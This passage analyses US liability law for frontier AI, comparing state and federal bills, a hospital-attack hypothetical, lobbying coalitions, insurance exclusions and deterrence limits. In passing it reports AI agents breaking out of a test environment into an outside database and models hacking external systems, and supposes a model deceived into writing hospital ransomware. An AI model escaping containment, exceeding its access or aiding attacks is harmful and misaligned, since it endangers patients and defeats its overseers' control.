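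The House subcommittee approved 11 other vehicle bills by voice vote on the day it split over the SELF DRIVE Act, so its members were willing to work together and disagreed about this bill in particular. When the full committee then approved a large vehicle package without the self-driving clauses, the sponsors lost the most natural bill to attach them to.

Delay in the second chamber matters most when a deadline is near. A House committee had finished its highway bill by late May 2026, but in June the Senate had no text, and by July Capito was planning an extension. Once leaders start preparing an extension, negotiators should assume it will carry little else. Capito had also discouraged colleagues from adding rail safety provisions to it, according to an E&E News headline that month, although rail safety had won a 54–11 vote in the House committee.

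## Comparing the liability clauses in frontier AI bills

Drafters of the self-driving bills had to work around a century of crash law, while frontier AI has almost no injury law of its own. Most frontier AI bills hardly mention lawsuits. They require developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and they let government lawyers seek fines from those that don't. A few bills also give victims a new claim, take existing claims away, or stop the states from making their own rules.

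| Text | Status | Who can enforce it | What compliance is worth to a developer | Effect on other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Attorney general | Evidence of reasonable care | Preserved other claims |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general | Avoids fines | Leaves injury law alone |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Attorney general | Avoids fines | Leaves injury law alone |
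| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in force January 2027 | State officials | Avoids fines | Leaves injury law alone |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled since May 2026 | Nobody | Immunity for the largest harms | Bars injury claims |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Introduced September 2025, no vote | Victims, federal and state attorneys general | Evidence only | Adds a federal claim |
| RISE Act (federal) | Introduced June 2025, no vote | Nobody | Immunity for errors in professionals' work | Bars some injury claims |
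| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal and state attorneys general | Avoids fines | Displaces state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, in committee | Federal and state attorneys general | Avoids fines | Displaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

The federal texts have the same January 2027 deadline as the self-driving bills. SB 3444 will also lapse that month, when the Illinois legislature's term ends.

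### Laws that fine developers but pay victims nothing

SB 1047 came closest to an ordinary injury rule. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from creating an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued over a violation that killed or injured someone. A good safety plan would have counted in the developer's favor without settling the case, much as compliance with a federal standard does for a carmaker. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them.

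SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the duty of care. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's legislators had passed a bill that forbade the release of an unreasonably risky model, but Governor Hochul signed it only after they agreed to rewrite it along California's lines. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which California and New York don't require, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives victims no right to sue.

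These laws could still help a victim indirectly. If a developer promised to test every model for hacking ability and then skipped a test, the victim's lawyer could use that as evidence. California courts also presume negligence when someone breaks a statute, but only if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. A developer sued over one death would argue that SB 53 is about disasters with more than 50 casualties. Developers can protect themselves by promising very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework.

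Analysts disagree about whether the proposed federal fines are harsher than state fines. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the June draft's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day as a vast increase over state caps of $1 million to $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the federal penalty may be milder, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. Both can be right. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million under the federal draft and perhaps $1 million in California, but California could charge several separate violations on one day. The fines go to the government in every case.

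### The Illinois shield for the largest disasters

SB 3444 would do the opposite of SB 1047. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it had:

1. published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model;
2. published a transparency report when it released the model.

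A critical harm is the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, "with no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under this threshold, if a model helps someone release a nerve agent, the people injured can all sue the developer for negligence if there are 99 of them, but none can if there are 100. A developer in a case near the threshold would therefore have an incentive to prove that the attack injured more people.

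The conditions are also easy to meet. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the protocol need only explain "whether and how" outsiders test the model, so it could say that they don't. The developer must have followed the protocol before release, but the text does not require it to do so afterwards. A company could promise to monitor for misuse, fail to do so, and stay protected as long as a court found it no worse than careless. A developer need not publish anything for a model that it does not reasonably expect to differ much from one it has already evaluated, so the shield could cover a model with new abilities that nobody expected.

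A second route to protection is even looser. A developer with a similar protocol is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it agrees to the European Union's safety requirements or signs an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements of that general kind in 2024. The agency does not have to find the model safe. Subsection (a) contains the exclusion for reckless and intentional harm as well as the two publishing conditions, so under a literal reading, a developer with a federal agreement could claim to have satisfied all of it, including the part about recklessness. A judge would probably reject that reading, since the bill's synopsis treats only the publishing duties as requirements, but a drafter could remove the doubt by referring to "paragraphs (1) and (2)" instead of all of subsection (a).

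There is a reasonable case for limiting liability for disasters. No insurer will write an unlimited policy, and a company that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion award has no extra reason to avoid a $100 billion one. Congress accepted a version of this argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But that law makes reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool to pay victims up to the cap. SB 3444 requires neither insurance nor a pool, so victims of the worst events could collect only if the person who misused the model had money.

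The bill never got a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended its deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Even as law, it would have expired if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so a developer could not have had both the Illinois shield and a national standard.

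### What "specifically regulating the development" would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deploying the model, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

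The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025, but the draft's reach is still hard to predict. It would clearly preempt a state law requiring developers to test for hacking ability before release. A law requiring a company to refuse users' hacking requests concerns deployment, which the draft leaves to the states, but the company might have to retrain the model to comply. Bullock expects courts to ask what a law does in practice. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

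The draft protected lawsuits better. It would preserve "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims", along with laws that apply generally, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Those general laws would include wrongful death statutes, which the savings clause in the 2026 self-driving bill does not mention.

The draft would still prevent state legislatures from imposing some liability that state courts could impose. If Ohio responded to a disaster by making developers liable for releasing a model without safeguards against hacking, the statute would have no effect for three years, because it would regulate the decision to release, which the draft counts as development. An Ohio jury could meanwhile hold a developer liable for the same release under the state's general product liability act. The Senate's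 2018 self-driving draft made the same distinction between general and specific statutes.

The June draft would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the department deliberately let developers choose among safeguards, they could try Honda's argument from *Geier* despite the savings clause.

The frontier sections returned on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in House committees. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary describes the clause as aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and gives no expiry date for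 it.

The new clause would spare most of the laws that worried Bullock, but in one respect it may be worse for victims. The summary of the June draft listed common-law remedies as preserved, while the July summary mentions only "generally applicable laws". The word "obligations" also resembles "requirements", which the Supreme Court read in *Riegel* to include common-law duties. A claim that a model was badly designed should be safe because it has nothing to do with transparency. A claim that the developer should have warned hospitals about a dangerous capability is more exposed, since the developer could call that warning a new duty to disclose. The victim would answer that negligence law applies to everyone. Adding "including common-law claims for damages" to the preserved list would settle the question.

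### Immunity for the auditors

Auditors are the only people the FRONTIER Act would clearly protect from lawsuits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organization," to judge whether they were managing catastrophic risks acceptably.

Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives such an organization immunity from all claims for loss resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed while licensed. The one exception is death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies, which requires something close to deliberate wrongdoing. The victim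 must:

- sue in federal court;
- prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases;
- survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any of the auditor's documents.

An auditor that followed its statutory duties and the government's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. This is a full compliance defence like the one Representative Mast sought for vehicle makers. The June draft's protection seems to have been broader, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions no exception.

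Without some protection from liability, few firms might agree to audit a company whose product could cause billions of dollars of harm. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock argues that under the Illinois law, where auditors have no license to lose, only the distant prospect of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. The federal bill replaces the prospect of a lawsuit with licensing, so the bill's value depends on how willing officials are to revoke a license.

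The immunity does not cover the developer, though a favorable audit would still help the developer in front of a jury. An unfavorable audit would help the victim, but the bill exempts assessment reports from public records requests, so her lawyer would have to sue before demanding the report. Crash victims have the same difficulty getting driving logs.

### Other federal proposals

The AI LEAD Act is the only one of the nine texts that would give injured people a new claim. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Victims could sue a developer for careless design or inadequate warnings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a bill from February 2026, would create similar claims under state law.

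Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers cases where a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on a model's wrong answer. The developer would be immune if it had published documents describing the model's design and known failures and kept them current. The professional would remain liable to the patient or client. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose a duty of care that both individuals and officials could enforce. It would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but keep the common law, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The institute argues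 that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A House Democrat has also circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

In September 2026 Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe releases. Unnamed aides and others in the talks described these terms to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the senators had published no text. The bill's effect on liability would depend largely on whether it let victims sue over a breach of the design duty, because federal courts rarely allow such lawsuits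 unless Congress clearly authorizes them.

### Executive action against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and use certain broadband grants as leverage. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI. The order also barely addresses ordinary injury suits, which rest on law that is older than AI.

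The White House went further in the National Policy Framework it sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, which asked Congress not to let states penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalize" means only fines, the request would not affect victims' lawsuits. If it includes damages, the request would protect developers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, as the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 did for gun makers. The gun law has exceptions, such as for companies that knowingly make illegal sales, but the framework, a short set of recommendations, lists none.

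### Whether an AI model is a product

A car, including its software, is clearly a product. Most states have not settled whether strict product liability applies to a frontier model, because courts have traditionally defined a product as tangible property, and chatbots and model-written code are intangible.

Three cases show how judges have approached the question.

- *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991): two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.
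- *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020): a woman claimed that a risk-scoring system had led New Jersey to release the man who killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the system was not a product under the state's statute, partly because it supplied information and recommendations.
- *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025): a mother sued over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled.

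Because it is unclear whether AI systems count as products, lawyers now plead both strict liability and negligence. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* reports that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after using a chatbot sued its maker on both grounds, with a design claim and a warning claim under each. Negligence does not require a product, so a plaintiff can still pursue that claim if a court decides the chatbot isn't one, but she must prove carelessness.

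The AI LEAD Act would settle for the whole United States whether AI software counts as a product. The European Union has already settled this with a 2024 directive, which treats software as a product if the maker puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not reduce the maker's liability because someone else's act also contributed to the harm.

### A hospital attack under each text

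Suppose a criminal opens an account with a frontier AI company and tells the model that he is a security researcher. The model finds a flaw in a hospital's remote login system and writes software that locks the hospital's computers. Ambulances go elsewhere, and a patient waits an extra 50 minutes for treatment and dies. The criminal is abroad and nobody can find him. The patient's family sues the hospital for weak security and also sues the AI company.

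The family first has to prove that the delay killed her. In 2020 a cyberattack disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but dropped it because they could not show that she would have lived without the delay. Civil cases have a lower standard of proof, but the family will still need medical experts.

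The second dispute is about how much the model contributed. The company will say that an ordinary hacker could have found the same flaw with public tools. Several texts address this. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help was "not otherwise publicly available". The company's own logs would be the best evidence in the lawsuit.

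The hardest question is whether the criminal's choice relieves the company of responsibility. Under the common law, a deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the injury, unless the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on an apartment door can be liable to a tenant whom a burglar attacks. The family would argue that hacking is why a developer needs safeguards. The company would cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the gun makers had no control over the criminals. A company that hosts its own model has more control than a gun maker, since it can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of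 that control.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable safeguards could have prevented it. The rule applied only to enforcement by the state, and the rewritten act left it out.

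The company might also cite Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. This defence looks weak because the model wrote the code itself, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

| Text | The family's claim against the AI company |
|---|---|
| Existing law | Survives, with causation, duty and product status unsettled |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Survives under existing law only; a broken safety promise may be evidence |
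| SB 1047 | Same, but the attorney general could also have sued if a violation caused the death |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Survives, because one death is too few and a human directed the attack |
| AI LEAD Act | Survives as a product claim; causation still unsettled |
| RISE Act | Unaffected, since the criminal is not a professional serving a client |
| Great American AI Act | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act | Design claim survives; failure-to-warn claim uncertain |
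| White House framework | Possibly barred, depending on what "penalize" covers |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Probably too small to trigger strict liability |

Small changes to the facts would change some of these answers. If the criminal gave one instruction and AI agents then shut down 40 hospitals on their own, and more than 100 people died, the Illinois shield would probably apply. Lawyers would argue over whether choosing the target was a "meaningful human intervention", and the company would now insist that its model had acted alone. If doctors working without records had asked a model for a drug dose and received a fatal answer, the RISE Act would protect the model's developer and leave the family to sue the doctors.

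According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act treats a "deployer" who intentionally misuses a system as its developer. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI product for personal or commercial purposes, so a criminal who misuses one would qualify. The clause adds a defendant without releasing the original developer, but the developer would cite it as a sign that Congress blames the misuser. A provision that a foreseeable crime does not by itself defeat a claim would help a victim's family more than classifying AI as a product.

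An arbitration clause would not stop the patient or her relatives from suing, because none of them had accepted the company's terms. The hospital might have accepted them if its staff used the same company's model for paperwork, and the company could then try to send the hospital's own claim for lost revenue to arbitration. The AI LEAD Act would forbid developers to impose terms on deployers that waive rights or dictate where they can sue. It would probably need wording as explicit as that of the Senate's 2018 self-driving draft to override the Federal Arbitration Act. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that burdened enforcement of its duties, but this would have mattered little because the attorney general enforced those duties and was not a party to the contracts.

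Even if the law allows the family's claim, they may not find a lawyer to bring it. Suppose their damages are $5 million and the experts in medicine, security and machine learning cost $1 million. The lawyer pays the experts, recovers that money only by winning, and takes a third of the damages. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, the lawyer expects to lose about $733,000, and would need a 37.5 per cent chance to break even. If settling the product question raised the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss would still be about $467,000. A lawyer would instead sue the hospital, which had a duty to its own patient and probably carries insurance.

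## Predicting coalitions and deadlocks over frontier AI liability

The family in the hospital example would have trouble finding a lawyer, and groups that lobby on liability choose their priorities much as lawyers choose cases. They work hardest on claims that their members already bring or pay. In AI, those are mostly claims by chatbot users and their families, while the frontier bills deal mainly with disasters that have not happened.

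### Trial lawyers and chatbot cases

In late 2023 Sean Domnick, then AAJ's president, gave a Senate forum a list of demands that closely resembled the association's demands on self-driving cars. He wanted Congress to preserve state statutes and common law, ban forced arbitration, and let injured people sue both the developer of an AI system and the business that used it. He also wanted it to define the harms people could sue over and deny AI companies Section 230 immunity. Domnick cited self-driving cars as a warning, complaining that technology companies had tried to turn every crash into a product liability case, which is harder for victims to win.

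His examples of harm included data breaches, missed diagnoses, biased hiring software and sexual deepfakes. He did not mention suicides, because the first well-known lawsuit over one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came the following year. In November 2025 two legal advocacy groups filed seven more suits, against OpenAI. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), cites those cases.

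By September 2026 chatbots were near the top of AAJ's agenda. In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, Lipsen (2026) gave first place to three bills to protect children online, including the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved them on 5 August with wording that she said would protect most families' right to sue. She also reported that AAJ had opposed a Federal Trade Commission policy statement in favor of national AI "guardrails". She named no frontier AI bill and did not mention catastrophic risk. Such columns follow Congress's calendar, so this one is only modest evidence of AAJ's priorities. But AAJ's endorsement of the AI LEAD Act also suggests that chatbots matter to it, since the sponsors' case for that bill rests largely on teenagers who died after using them.

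Chatbot cases suit lawyers who work for a share of the award because there is already a client, the defendant is rich, the conversation logs are evidence, and usually no criminal was involved in causing the injury. Lawyers cannot sign up the victims of a future disaster. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would bring a law firm $50 million in fees, it would be worth $500,000 a year on average, but the firm would earn nothing from it in 99 years out of 100. AAJ therefore has less reason to spend money seeking a new legal claim for disaster victims, though it still has reason to oppose a shield like the one in Illinois, because its members would want those cases after a disaster and because one shield is a precedent for the next.

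State legislators have also concentrated on chatbots. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reports that by April 2026, 25 states were considering laws that would expose companies to lawsuits for failing to protect chatbot users, and three had passed one. New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October, would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) traces it to the model bill, which EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a child-safety group.

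### The AI companies disagree

Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, the liability shield for the largest disasters, and that Anthropic opposed it. In 2024, OpenAI had also opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked legislators to amend it to punish companies after a disaster instead of policing their safety plans beforehand. Anthropic then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

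In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the labs of wanting a "liability shield" and said the administration would refuse. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports his remarks, and also that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a slower pace and government help in making safety standards binding, and Sam Altman of OpenAI for government guardrails. Neither asked for immunity. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill gives Bessent's charge some basis, but Anthropic's record contradicts it.

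McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has helped draft state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions for some of its main products. In 2017, General Motors similarly promoted a self-driving bill that suited its own business.

### Investors, business users and the Chamber

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million that favors a single national rule for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

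Some investors, including Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that lawsuits can discipline AI companies without new regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that the companies should pay for harm but thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules. The administration has made much the same argument as Sacks. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Yet the White House framework would bar the hospital family's claim if, as the Institute for Security and Technology reads it in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, it covers damages as well as fines. People who prefer liability to regulation could show they mean it by endorsing a bill that lets victims sue.

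The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and its legal institute campaigns against lawsuits generally. But its members include AI developers and many more deployers, and a liability rule can set the two groups against each other. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Many states protect car dealers in the same way. Developers' standard contracts shift the cost back to deployers, since they commonly limit a business customer's recovery to about a year's fees.

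A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would divide responsibility differently. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A hospital that gave an AI agent unrestricted access to its network might have to defend itself under that rule, so hospitals have reason to prefer the AI LEAD Act.

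### Insurers are leaving AI out of their policies

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that took effect in January 2026 and exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

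Insurers fear that one fault will produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Munich Re and some Lloyd's insurers sell AI cover, but its limits are far below the sums in the frontier AI bills.

These exclusions matter politically because deployers without coverage will want developers to reimburse them. A retailer whose policy no longer covers its chatbot, for example, has to pay injured customers itself. Where an insurer does pay, as a hospital's cyber insurer might after an attack, it would want the developer's logs to support its own claim, just as car insurers want crash data.

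### State officials, unions and AI safety groups

Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Seventeen Republican governors had done the same in June 2025. Governors are less keen on new lawsuits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, though in 2025 he signed a law that lets injured users sue the operators of companion chatbots.

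AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers, and the American Federation of Teachers joined about 130 groups in a letter against the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, published the letter. Unions probably care more about state power over AI in the workplace than about who pays for injuries. They have no demand as concrete as the Teamsters' demand for a human in the cab.

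AI safety groups also opposed the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect at least as much as it preempted. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

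Trahan then moved partly toward the critics. Her July bill had a narrower preemption clause, and in October she released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). The timing is consistent with the advertisements having worked, but unions and consumer groups had criticized her too, and by October AI companies had disclosed several cases of their own models hacking outside systems, which gave her a separate reason to act.

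Safety groups and trial lawyers may not stay allied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches to harm by AI agents: liability, immunity for companies that accept outside audits and publish more about their practices, and a compensation scheme that pays victims without assigning fault. A group that mainly wants to prevent disasters could accept immunity in exchange for good audits. If AAJ, the trial lawyers' association, accepted the same deal, its members would give up cases and earn nothing from the audits.

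### Where the comparison with vehicles holds

Opponents of a federal AI bill can keep state injury law by blocking the bill, as in the vehicle fight. Industry again wants preemption before federal standards exist. The June draft would have displaced state laws on enactment, while the Commerce Department would have written minimum standards later, if at all. NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) overstated the industry's enthusiasm when it claimed that Big Tech was celebrating the draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the draft to die in the House, partly because some companies opposed it.

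But inaction helps victims of AI less than it helps crash victims, because state crash law is well developed and the law on frontier models is mostly unsettled. Federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in software. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". AAJ therefore wants to block preemption and win a new legal claim. In the vehicle fight, it stood to gain mainly an arbitration ban.

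AI developers also need a federal statute less than carmakers did. Federal law limits how many cars without steering wheels a maker can put on the road, but it does not limit how many people can use a chatbot. Their main reason to want a bill is to escape state laws, so they may offer little in return.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest gap is that frontier AI has no agency like NHTSA. In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately but specified no penalty. AAJ can contest NHTSA's rules one at a time, as it did last summer when it filed objections to proposals to reduce crash reporting and allow cars without manual brakes. It has few comparable AI rules to contest.

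Without binding rules, carelessness is also harder to prove. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that if an autonomous car ran a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's data. Some AI failures are nearly as clear, such as when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026 and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a jury would not recognize any broken rule if a model's answer to a chemistry question helped a poisoner months later.

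Car owners must carry insurance, and millions of crashes a year give insurers the data to price it. No insurer has claims data on AI agents like the data Swiss Re used to compare Waymo with human drivers. The businesses that rogue agents have harmed so far can afford lawyers who charge by the hour, so their cases will not bring AAJ's members much work.

### How a firm's assets limit deterrence

A crash rarely costs more than a large carmaker can pay, but an AI disaster might cost more than a developer owns. Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of $100 billion in harm, and the developer has $20 billion in assets. The expected harm is $100 million. The developer can pay at most $20 billion, so its expected payment is $20 million, and it has no financial reason to buy a $40 million safeguard that would remove the risk.

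| Arrangement | Victims could collect | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited assets | $100 billion | $100 million |
| $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | $20 million |
| $20 billion in assets, triple damages | $20 billion | $20 million |
| $20 billion in assets plus $30 billion of compulsory insurance | $50 billion | $50 million |
| $20 billion in assets plus $10 billion from each of four rivals | $60 billion | $20 million, and $10 million for each rival |

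The third row shows why a harsher liability rule does not help once the developer's money runs out. In the fourth row, the premium is $30 million, assuming that the insurer charges only the expected loss. The developer would buy the safeguard if the insurer cut the premium by the amount the safeguard reduces the expected loss. In the last row, the developer's rivals would together save $40 million if it bought the safeguard, so they have a reason to insist that it does.

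The example understates deterrence for some firms. The owners of a developer worth $500 billion could lose much more than $20 billion if a court could reach that value before the disaster destroyed it. Alphabet has more to lose than a start-up, so the same liability rule should make Alphabet more careful and give it more reason to lobby for a cap.

Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make up the missing deterrence. If the same weakness also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident, punitive damages of $800 million for that accident would add $80 million to the developer's expected cost, bringing it to the full $100 million. AI safety groups and trial lawyers could both support this, because it would pay lawyers in cases that are likely to happen. But the award would be 80 times the victim's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme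 Court held that few awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional. Caps on punitive damages, like Utah's bar on them for self-driving systems, would also rule out such an award.

### Who would ask for a public backstop

Nuclear companies pressed for the Price-Anderson Act because they would not build reactors without a limit on liability. Today that law requires about $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site, backed by an industry pool of roughly $16 billion. AI developers are already building without a liability cap, and bankruptcy limits their losses without requiring them to pay into a pool. They would probably want a cap and a backstop only if Congress or several large states first imposed strict liability.

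Deployers have a stronger reason to want a backstop. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and lenders would not finance large buildings without that cover. Property owners and other business customers lobbied alongside the insurers, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act required insurers to offer the cover and committed the government to pay most of the largest losses. Hospitals, banks and retailers would be in a similar position if AI exclusions became standard and their lenders or customers objected. That pressure has not appeared yet, because most exclusions are new and optional.

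Compulsory insurance would help trial lawyers by giving them a defendant who can pay, but they would oppose the liability cap that usually comes with it. AI safety groups have the clearest reason to want insurers monitoring developers. However, they would not pay premiums or collect claims, and they have little to offer a company that resists.

### The case against using vehicles as a guide

Congress passes very few of the bills that members introduce, so one could predict that a frontier AI bill will probably stall without knowing about the SELF DRIVE Act. The vehicle record also covers only one long fight with no final result, so it can't show which strategies win.

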